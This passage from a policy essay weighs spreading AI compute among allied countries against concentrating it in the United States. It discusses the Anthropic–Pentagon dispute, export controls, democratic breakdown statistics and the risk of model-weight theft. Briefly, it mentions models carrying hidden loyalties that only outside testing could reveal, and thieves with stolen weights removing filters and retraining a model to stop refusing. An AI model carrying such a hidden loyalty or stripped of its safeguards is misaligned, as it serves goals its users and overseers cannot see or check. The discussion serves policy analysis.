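Compute is also a worse commodity to withhold than oil, because oil left in the ground keeps most of its value while idle chips become obsolete. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips make up for a 10% loss in about six weeks. Prices would still be higher than without the loss, because demand would have grown too, but after a year the missing chips would be only 4% of the total. Withholding 10% would also require many countries to act together, since it is more than half of all the compute outside the United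 States and China.

A modest share of compute in other countries can cause a sharp but brief shock. That could deter a government that still worries about its economy and the next election. It would do much less to deter one that had already secured its power and could reserve the remaining chips for itself.

### Experts abroad who can detect abuse

Foreign experts could warn the world that a model has a hidden loyalty, or that a government has acquired a dangerous ability. This requires skilled people, a capable model to study and independence from the government in question. It requires comparatively little compute, because testing a model takes only enough chips to run it many times. A few hundred or a few thousand chips would be enough for much of this work, and a country with 0.1% of the world's compute has more than that.

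Access to the models is a much harder constraint. Someone looking for a hidden loyalty may need the model weights, since a well-hidden one might never show in ordinary conversation. Even full access to a model would not reveal what a government was doing with its own copy. The developer may know no more about that than a foreign laboratory does. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to its models and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used them. Experts abroad can do most to expose a fault in the AI itself. They would still need witnesses or leaked documents to expose what a government does with a working model.

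### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

That ruling came out of a recent dispute that tested whether an AI company can refuse its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

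Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its service without restrictions. Lin noted that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to national security.

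Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies that already relied on it up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal notice followed on 4 March, and the company sued under two laws.

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. Lin considered a law that Congress wrote to guard against an adversary sabotaging those systems. That law doesn't let the Pentagon forbid contractors from dealing with the company elsewhere. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its models in the middle of a war. Lin found that Anthropic could not do so. Anthropic cannot access, change or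 shut down a model after delivering it. A developer running its own models in Frankfurt could still change them or shut them down. A government that has the weights on its own machines can keep using them whatever the developer or a foreign host decides.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and that the Pentagon had broken the law on supply-chain risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. About a week later, a senior Pentagon official said that the supply-chain risk label still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a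 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

It stood because the other lawsuit, over a designation under a separate 2018 law, was still open. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, citing the danger that overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail.

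On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open when he wrote on 20 November, so Anthropic goes into December 2026 shut out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors.

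Judges reviewed the orders and struck some of them down, so this was not a political failure in the sense of a government with no effective check. But Anthropic was doing roughly what a soldier does when he refuses an order, and its refusal had little effect on what the Pentagon could do. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A government that needs millions of soldiers cannot easily work around refusal by many of them, but when a handful of companies can each supply the same service, all of them have to refuse to have the same effect.

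Foreign compute alone would have given Anthropic limited protection. Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging part of the government's action against the company, because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing capacity and both sell to the Pentagon. If courts had let the order stand, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute. Moving that compute to Frankfurt would not have changed this, since Amazon would still have owned it and still been a Pentagon contractor. Protection from this kind of order requires data centres whose owners do not depend on the American government for business.

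A second dispute showed how far American control over models extends. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. The company then withdrew both models for everyone, Newsday (2026) reported. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to general use, but the stronger model, Mythos 5, went only to American organisations that the government had approved. A European laboratory with plenty of chips could not have studied either model during those weeks, and it still could not have studied Mythos 5 afterwards.

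### Leicht's case for a sizeable minority

Leicht wrote in the week after Hegseth's announcement, and he thinks it would be good for the world if allied democracies hosted a sizeable minority of American developers' compute, along with some of their business and government work. He does not mind which developer goes first. The aim is to make the Western supply of AI less vulnerable to passing political trends in one country. He gives allies three reasons to want this:

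- They gain the leverage described above.
- They can hold developers to their contracts, because a company that cut off a host's access to its latest model could lose the use of its data centre there.
- They can tax some of the income that AI moves from workers to companies, which would matter a lot if income-tax revenue collapsed.

To attract developers, he proposes government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, looser copyright and data rules for training, quick permits for data centres and power plants, and competitive corporate taxes. He warns against public campaigns to poach a company. Because the administration knows that Anthropic cannot leave, an offer would give the company no bargaining power and would invite retaliation.

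He still calls the American project "the best realistic bet we have". He asserts this more than he argues for it, but his reasoning is fairly clear. American AI is better than what US allies can build, the allies cannot catch up on compute in time, and AI is not going to make Europe dominant. He thinks the useful question is how allies can make a good version of American leadership more likely than a bad one. They can offer stable institutions and predictable regulation, and become a credible alternative if Washington overreaches.

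In the portfolio model, moving only ten points abroad does net harm. But Leicht hopes that a foreign share will also make American failure less likely, an effect the model leaves out. Suppose it lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 8%, which cuts the domination risk by two points. If the host countries become holders themselves, the any-holder risk rises from 19% to about 25.5%, and the transfer is worthwhile if domination is at least 3.2 times as bad as any-holder harm. If they only host American-owned data centres, there is no new holder and both risks fall, though the extra sites still create opportunities for theft. Leicht's argument therefore depends on whether a foreign share would restrain Washington, which nobody has measured.

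### Whether hosts would use their leverage

A host that switches off a data centre hurts itself first, because its own firms and hospitals may run on the same machines and the operator will stop investing there. Other countries share the benefit but not these losses. Leicht sees a similar problem within the coalition he proposes, where every member would pay to attract developers but only some would get the data centres and tax revenue. Many likely hosts also rely on the United States for defence, so it is hard to imagine them turning off American data centres over an abuse inside America.

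Timing also weakens this leverage. Early in a political failure, a shutdown could influence a government that still cares about prices and voters, but the abuse might look too small or uncertain to justify the cost. Later, when the danger to other countries is obvious and they would accept heavy losses, the government might no longer care about prices. Hosts could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a shutdown and who would compensate whom. Without such an agreement, a possible shutdown would probably serve mainly as a vague background threat in other negotiations, which is worth something but less than the OPEC comparison implies.

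The leading state can also threaten host countries, and it has more ways to do so than they have to threaten it. Washington can refuse licences for new chips, restrict the use of American data centres from abroad, and order a developer to shut out foreigners, as it did in June. Leicht proposes presenting the policy as good for American business and letting Washington limit what technology may leave. This might get the data centres built, but it makes the hedge depend on the consent of the government it is meant to guard against. An administration in decline would have strong reason to tighten those limits just before it became dangerous.

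Even without that consent, a country with a domestic operator, staff who know the machines and a tested open model could keep its hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off, though its hardware would age each year. Domestic ownership is expensive and gives up some of the advantages of hosting a frontier developer, but it would still protect the country after relations with Washington had broken down.

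## Whether holdings in different countries are independent of each other

Compute in a second country protects against political failure in the first only if the second government is still sound when the first one fails, and can still run its machines. Neither condition is certain, because democracies tend to decline in groups, the leading state can interfere with chips in other countries in many ways, and nearly every holder depends on the same factories in Taiwan.

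### How often democracies break down

No government has yet used advanced AI to escape every check on its power, so there are no statistics on this kind of political failure. The nearest substitute is data on democratic breakdown, in which a democracy becomes an autocracy. The match is loose because many autocracies still hold elections that the opposition can contest and sometimes win.

Rich democracies have been much less likely to fall than poor ones. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. In the poorest countries, democracies had an expected lifespan of about eight years. No democracy fell in a country with income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, the level in Argentina in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones fell.

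That income threshold has not held. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onward, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough for a democracy. The report uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that asks thousands of scholars to rate countries' political institutions. By 2018, Hungary's income was about twice Argentina's in 1975, after inflation. Przeworski and Limongi mostly asked whether the people in power could lose an election, so they might have classified Hungary differently.

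A democracy's age seems to protect it too, though the effect is hard to separate from that of wealth because most old democracies are rich. Hungary was fairly rich but had been a democracy for only about 20 years when its decline began. India, which Nord and colleagues also class as an electoral autocracy, had been a democracy for about 60 years with one interruption, but it was poor. No democracy as old and as rich as the American one has broken down.

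How reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If about 20 countries have each been old, rich democracies for 50 years, that makes 1,000 country-years without a breakdown. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest annual risk that fits such a record is three divided by the number of years, or 0.3%, which comes to about 6% over 20 years. Daniel Treisman, in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), also used historical breakdowns and concluded that one in the United States was extremely unlikely.

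Treisman wrote before President Trump's second term. Nord and colleagues now list the United States among 44 countries that are autocratising, or becoming substantially less democratic. For the first time in over 50 years, it is no longer classed as a liberal democracy. It is now an electoral democracy, which has free elections but weaker limits on the executive, though it is close enough to the boundary that it could still belong in the higher category. Their measure of Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025. The overall US democracy score also fell that year, and only 35 one-year falls in any country since 1789 have been larger.

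Elections are the main exception. Nord and colleagues found that the electoral parts of American democracy had stayed stable, and the 2026 midterms support that finding. The Democrats swept them on 3 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on American technology controls. Voters can still check a president by giving the other party control of Congress.

Once a democracy starts to decline, though, the record is much worse. Of the 44 autocratising countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those (54%) have become autocracies. The true rate could be higher, because eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last. Without those eight, it is 15 of 20 (75%). The rate could also be lower, because the list covers only declines still under way and so omits democracies that recovered, such as Brazil and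 Poland. All 15 countries that became autocracies were poorer than the United States.

Expert ratings do not settle which comparison fits. Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of US democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. These ratings measure the quality of democracy at the time of each survey and are little help in estimating the odds of a breakdown. Pew Research Center describes three other sets of ratings, by V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. At least V-Dem and Freedom House rely on expert judgement, so any mistake that scholars share would affect both.

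The estimate of p for the United States therefore depends mostly on the comparison group. It is at most a few per cent over 20 years among old, rich democracies, and closer to half among democracies already in decline. The portfolio model's 10% lies between these figures, but the case for spreading compute depends more on how the American risk compares with other countries' than on its absolute size.

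Several of the countries with the largest plans for new compute are not democracies. Nord and colleagues class the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections for the executive. Neither has a democracy that could break down, so the question is what their rulers would do with AI. A 10% chance of abuse looks far too low for a government with no effective check on it. Germany, Japan and South Korea are liberal democracies, so moving compute from Virginia to Abu Dhabi is a different policy from moving it to Munich.

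### Whether they break down together

Democratic decline comes in waves. The present one has lasted about 25 years, and Nord and colleagues count 105 episodes of decline in 75 countries during it. The number of countries autocratising at the same time rose from 12 in 2005 to 50 in 2021, then fell to 44 in 2025. V-Dem's steering committee gave a less alarming account when it released the same data, pointing out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

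These counts allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between failures. V-Dem covers about 180 countries, so about 7% of them were autocratising in 2005 and 25% in 2025. Suppose the world spends half its time in years like each. A country is then autocratising 16% of the time on average, and the rate swings 9 points either side of that. The correlation between two countries is the variance of the rate divided by the variance for a single country:

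r = 0.09² / (0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.06

Even in a bad year, three quarters of countries are not autocratising, so one country's decline is only weak evidence of another's. If the risk for each of the five equal holders in the example swings by the same proportion and still averages 10%, it is about 4% in good times and 16% in bad ones. The chance that three or more fail is then about 1.5%, up from 0.86% with a constant 10% risk, but still far below the 10% risk with a single holder. Worldwide waves of the size V-Dem has recorded would therefore only slightly weaken the case for spreading compute.

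Some countries are more closely tied than the average over all pairs suggests, however, and the likely holders are not a random sample. Besides the United States, the list of 44 includes the United Kingdom and seven members of the European Union, among them Italy and Greece. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky gives a reason to expect such ties in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), where he argues that waves of regime change follow sudden shifts in power among the leading states. A newly powerful state can impose its own kind of government by force, reward imitators with trade and aid, and attract others by its success.

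Democracy spread after the Allied victory in 1918 and again after the Soviet collapse. In the 1930s the Depression discredited the democracies while Nazi Germany's economy recovered, and fascist movements gained ground in Europe and Latin America. After 1945 the American and Soviet systems both spread, mostly to countries where the United States or the Soviet Union had power.

On this account, the influence runs mainly from the leading state to the others. A political failure in Norway would hardly affect the United States, but a failed American government with most of the world's AI would have all three of Gunitsky's means of influence. If the United States has 49% of compute, China 10% and three other states about 14% each, domination requires an American failure and at least one more. With independent failures, the risk of domination is 3.4%. If an American failure raised each of the other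 states' chances of failing from 10% to 30%, the risk would be 7.6%. If it raised them to 50%, the risk would be 9.4%, close to the 10% chance of an American failure alone, so spreading the compute would achieve almost nothing.

Nobody knows how strong this effect would be, and a leading state can also push other countries away from its example. In spring 2025, voters in Canada and Australia re-elected centre-left governments that had been behind in the polls a few months earlier, and many commentators attributed the recoveries to dislike of Trump. If the American government failed, some allies might respond by strengthening their own institutions. The effect on them probably depends on whether the US government still has to persuade them or can coerce them.

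AI could also cause failures to coincide in ways that past waves give no evidence about. If it lets a ruler do without soldiers and officials, as Davidson and his co-authors argue, it might do so in many countries within a few years. Plotters in one country could copy a method that worked in another. Governments may also run the same few models. A hidden loyalty in a model that 20 allied ministries used would compromise all of them at once, even if their elections were independent. Holders could reduce this risk by using different models and checking them separately, but each would need a good model of its own, or at least an open one that its own experts had tested.

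### How the leading state reaches chips abroad

Even if other governments stay sound, they may be unable to use the chips on their territory if Washington objects. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu judge sovereignty over compute by where a data centre is, who runs it and who designed its chips. American and Chinese companies run nearly all the cloud hubs in the researchers' census, so a country that reduces its dependence on one of these powers usually becomes more dependent on the other, unless it builds its own cloud company.

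American export law still applies to American-designed chips after they leave the country, so a foreign owner may need a licence to resell them. The executive can rewrite these rules without Congress, and in 2026 it both tightened and loosened them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2026, relaxed the policy for certain chips bound for China. Officials now review those applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

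On 16 November the same office filed a rule tightening the restrictions, which took effect three days later. A data centre in any country now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The US government thereby claims a say in which customers a foreign data centre may accept. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

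The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which only have to report what they send. A Brazilian company therefore needs the US government's permission to build a frontier data centre in São Paulo, while an American company generally does not. This encourages countries to host American companies' compute and makes it harder for them to hold their own.

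American export controls can still affect chips that are already running. In May the bureau published guidance on chips for companies with headquarters in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing such chips "until further notice from BIS", but did not define a bona fide operator. The bureau could later withdraw this permission.

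Washington can also act against a single company. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. American suppliers generally need a licence to sell to anyone on that list.

Cutting off new chips is the slowest of these measures but may be the most effective. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that keeps its chips but receives no new ones would see its share halve about every nine months. A 10% share would fall to 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. Even China is exposed to this kind of pressure. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen America's lead over China in available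 compute in 2027 from six to one to 12 to one.

Emergency economic powers work much faster. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze assets and forbid Americans to provide services. After Trump used it in 2025 to impose sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court itself. A ministry that rents its AI from an American cloud company could lose access in the same way, with much more at stake than email. The company might also have to hand over the ministry's data, wherever it was stored.

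Chips also need driver updates and security fixes, which mostly come from the designer. If these were cut off, a data centre could keep running on its existing software, but its operators would have to find and fix faults themselves. They would also struggle to run new models that depend on newer software.

In the portfolio model, compute that the leading state can disable offers no protection against that state. If a failed American government with 49% could switch off the three allied holders in the earlier example, only its own chips and China's 10% would still be running, and it would have 83% of the working total. The move that cut the nominal American share below half would have left the domination risk unchanged.

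### Whether a developer could leave

Leicht concluded that no allied country has enough compute to take in a whole frontier developer. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research argues that American law would probably prevent such a move as well. To escape the US government's control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept renting from an American cloud company, the government could still enforce its orders through that supplier.

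The president could block each of these moves except the departure of individual staff. Taking controlled chips out of the country is an export even if the company sells nothing, so he can stop it by changing the export rules. The emergency powers act covers most of the rest, because moving abroad almost always involves transactions with foreigners. It allows him to freeze money and physical assets and, on Redwood's reading, to stop the transfer of model weights. Breaking either set of rules is a crime, so the company's executives would risk prison.

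A frontier company could not move its chips abroad in secret, because it would have to move millions of them while hundreds of its employees changed countries. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand.

A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. It would still need chips, and Washington could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it. International banks that do business in the United States would avoid it, so even paying salaries would be hard. Taking the weights along illegally would be risky, since a very capable model that appeared without a large training run would look suspicious. Redwood adds that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than nationalising it, because the president can't seize private property without Congress.

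The legal argument has a weakness. The emergency powers act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and an American company that has fallen out with its own government does not fit that description well. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood answers that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act is meant for blocking transactions. That seems right, and even a company that won in court might have lost its investors by then.

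Redwood's weakest assumption is that Washington would resist a slow shift abroad as well as a sudden exit. Much of its evidence is about the shock of a sudden exit, which it compares to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The November rule suggests that Washington is relaxed about gradual expansion, because it allows American companies to put chips in five more countries with little more than a report. Redwood also says it found no good estimates of where each company's compute is, so it is unclear how far this expansion has already gone.

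A developer could therefore build up sites, staff and customers abroad for years, often with official approval. But the operation would still belong to an American company, and the exemption in the November rule depends on American headquarters. As soon as the company moved its head office abroad, it would need licences like everyone else. So Redwood's argument is strong against leaving in a crisis but weaker against the gradual build-up that Leicht proposes, which reduces a company's dependence on Washington without ending it.

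### One chip supply for everyone

Even a compute holder that faces no interference from the US government needs new chips, and so depends on TSMC. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwanese factories make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of American demand by the end of Trump's term, and the Taiwanese government has called a shift of that size impossible.

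A war over Taiwan would be the worst case. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China conflict there would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, roughly 9.6% of world output, and severely restrict access to advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes the American lead in AI as dependent on Taiwan's supply chain.

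A halt in chip production is a different kind of common cause from a wave of autocracy, because it would not make any government abuse its power. Existing chips would go on working, so countries' shares of compute would stay roughly as they were when production stopped. The United States would keep its 72%, and countries that had planned to build up a share from new chips would not get them. Anyone who wants to spread compute therefore has a reason to do it early.

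The freeze would give host states much more leverage over governments that rely on machines in their territory. Normally, new chips would soon make up for any that a host switched off, but with production stopped, the loss would last as long as the freeze did.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a break in trade. The estimate covers chips in the whole economy, so it does not directly measure how much AI compute either country would lose. China remains exposed even though it makes its own AI chips, because Huawei needs foreign memory to make them in quantity. Epoch AI thinks that without this memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

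American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy originates there, as does about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. American allies also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that goes into AI accelerators. The allies could threaten to withhold these goods from a failed American government, but Washington could withhold American parts that ASML needs, so both sides would lose heavily.

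Electricity costs can also rise in many countries at once. When war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, power costs rose significantly in much of Europe and Asia. Epoch AI found that they did not rise in the United States, because American gas exporters were already shipping as much as their terminals could handle, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price. If a dozen allied countries took over part of America's compute, they would have separate governments, but the same gas shock would raise power costs in many of them.

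### What a host state keeps

People who favour spreading compute can rightly reply that a data centre on a country's own soil gives its government some power whatever happens elsewhere. Officials can inspect the site, tax it, bargain over its terms or cut its electricity, and American law cannot physically stop them.

These powers differ in how independent they are. The power to tax or shut down a site does not depend on who designed the chips, who wrote the model or whether TSMC is still producing. Inspection is weaker, because an official who can see every server may still be unable to tell what encrypted work the servers are doing. Bargaining power depends on how much the US government can threaten in return, and that government has a record of pressing allies hard. Redwood's examples include the sanctions that pushed European companies out of Iran and the threats that made allies enforce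 chip controls against China.

A host's most dependable power is therefore to stop work on its territory. By the earlier estimate of American legal reach, American-run sites abroad hold only about 10% of the world's compute. If every foreign host shut them down, the United States would still have about 80% of what remained (72 of 90 points). A shutdown could raise prices and embarrass a government, as Leicht argues, but it could not end American dominance of compute.

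Running AI against Washington's wishes requires much more than a site abroad. The table compares common arrangements, assuming the United States is the state that fails. A halt in Taiwanese chip production would hurt all of them, though the one using Chinese chips might be affected less if those chips were made in Chinese factories.

| Arrangement | Independent of Washington | Still dependent on Washington |
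|---|---|---|
| American-run data centre on foreign soil | Inspection, taxation and the power to shut the site down | Daily operation, models, software updates and new chips |
| American developer with many staff and sites abroad | Local staff and premises | Headquarters, money, model weights and new chips |
| Locally owned data centre with American chips and a rented American model | Daily operation and the power to shut the site down | The model, software updates and new chips |
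| Locally owned data centre with American chips and a tested open-weight model | Daily operation and the model | Software updates and new chips, so its share of world compute halves about every nine months in a cut-off |
| Locally owned data centre with Chinese chips and an open-weight Chinese model | Daily operation, the model and most of the hardware supply | Access to international banks, while dependence for new chips moves to Beijing |

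## Theft, misuse and attack: how risk grows with the number of holders

When a country's compute depends less on Washington, its safety depends more on the country's own officials, guards and neighbours. Each new holder adds a government that could misuse AI, a network that thieves could break into and usually a building that an enemy could bomb. The portfolio model counted misuse as part of any-holder harm, the harm that one failed or careless holder can cause, but it left out theft and attack.

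### Drawing from the urn

The best-known version of the general argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for beneficial technologies, and some are grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because building one takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. If anyone could have made one at home, a few people among billions would have used theirs, even if everyone else opposed it.

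People who want fewer AI projects apply the same reasoning to AI systems. Their urn contains possible AIs, and the bad ones are those that don't do what their developers intend. Better safety research lowers the proportion of bad ones, but each independent project still draws another ball. If a single bad AI could cause a catastrophe, having fewer projects is safer.

Some risks, though, depend on the number of models trained rather than the number of holders. Five governments that run the same American model share a single chance that it has a dangerous flaw, while one developer that trains ten models takes ten such chances. Splitting a fixed stock of chips among five holders could even mean fewer of the largest training runs. But each holder does add a separate chance that its government abuses the AI, that its staff lose control of it or that someone steals it.

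The argument also assumes that attack is easier than defence. In a note to his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why he worries about large actors seizing power but small actors causing destruction. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. Weak actors can cause destruction wherever doing harm is much easier than preventing it, and the danger then grows with their number. This is the same distinction as the one between domination harm and any-holder harm.

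Amodei thinks attack and defence may be more evenly matched with cyberattacks than with biological weapons. A released virus spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. An extra holder is therefore a serious worry if its AI could help make a pathogen. If the main danger is hacking, an extra holder might also be useful, because it can repair software and share warnings. Amodei also says that countermeasures against AI-armed autocracies will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI, which is a reason for having more than one holder.

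Bostrom's remedy creates a problem for anyone who uses his argument against spreading compute. He says that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger policing and global governance, and that the vulnerable world hypothesis offers a new way to judge the risks and benefits of moving towards ubiquitous surveillance or a world order with a single dominant power. The hedge is meant to insure against such a power, because a government strong enough to prevent every technological catastrophe would do enormous damage if it failed politically.

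### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance, over some period, of a serious leak, in which someone steals or releases a model that could help cause a catastrophe. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one among n holders is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one holder, 14% for three, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

Some holders will be less secure than others. If four of the five have a 1% chance of a leak and the fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is again 23%. Halving the risk at each of the four more secure holders lowers it only to 22%, but leaving out the fifth lowers it to 4%. A thief who can choose where to break in makes the imbalance worse, because he will target the fifth. The group's security therefore depends mainly on its weakest member, and less on the number of members.

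Adding leaks to the portfolio model moderately weakens the case for spreading. If each holder has a 10% chance of political failure and a 5% chance of a leak, its chance of causing any-holder harm is 14.5%. The break-even ratio is how many times worse domination must be than any-holder harm for spreading to be worthwhile. For five independent holders, leaks raise it from 3.4 to 4.4. This treats every leak as a catastrophe. If only one leak in five led to one, the ratio would be 3.6.

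### How secure model weights are

Nobody has good figures for the risk of model weights leaking. Stolen weights are harder to detect than stolen chips, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. The developer may never notice the theft, and may keep quiet if it does.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand most operations by the most capable state intelligence services. It lists 38 ways of getting at the weights and concludes that protecting them against the strongest states would take much more investment over several years.

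A model is also exposed to theft wherever it runs. Every data centre that serves it to users needs a copy of the weights, so a developer that opens a site in Frankfurt adds a copy even if Germany never becomes a holder. Encryption helps, but a hostile host government that controls the building has plenty of time to try to extract the weights from the hardware. If a holder has its own developer, that developer's researchers also know how to train the next model and can take that knowledge to another employer.

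A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters to catch those that get through. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it not to refuse. A few hundred chips may be enough for this, since a group seeking help with a pathogen doesn't need to serve millions of users.

A stolen model gives the thief only a temporary lead over the best open-weight model, so what the thief gains depends on what open models can already do. If open models ever become good enough to help with a biological weapon, a leak from a new holder will add little to that danger. Before then, even a few months' lead could matter a great deal.

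Most of this argument applies only to holders of valuable weights. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips has no secret model to lose, though it can still misuse the chips.

### What chip smuggling shows

Chips are easier to count than copied files, but large numbers have still been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

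Epoch AI estimated the trade in two ways. On the export side, it added up public allegations by prosecutors and journalists, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for errors, then scaled it up to include undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the volume each handles and allowed for buyers who do not use the open market. It repeated both calculations many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median was 530,000 for the export side and 700,000 for the Chinese side, and the published figure blends the two.

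The detection rate is the weakest part of this method. Epoch AI based it partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from chip smuggling. Two earlier estimates, by CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk, are broadly consistent with the new one. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market also follows CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

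Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged volume. One involves servers from an American manufacturer, and the other involves a gap of about 50,000 chips between what a Singapore cloud company imported and what Nvidia counted at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. If the allegations are true, most of the known chips got through a very small number of weak points, as in the example with one careless holder.

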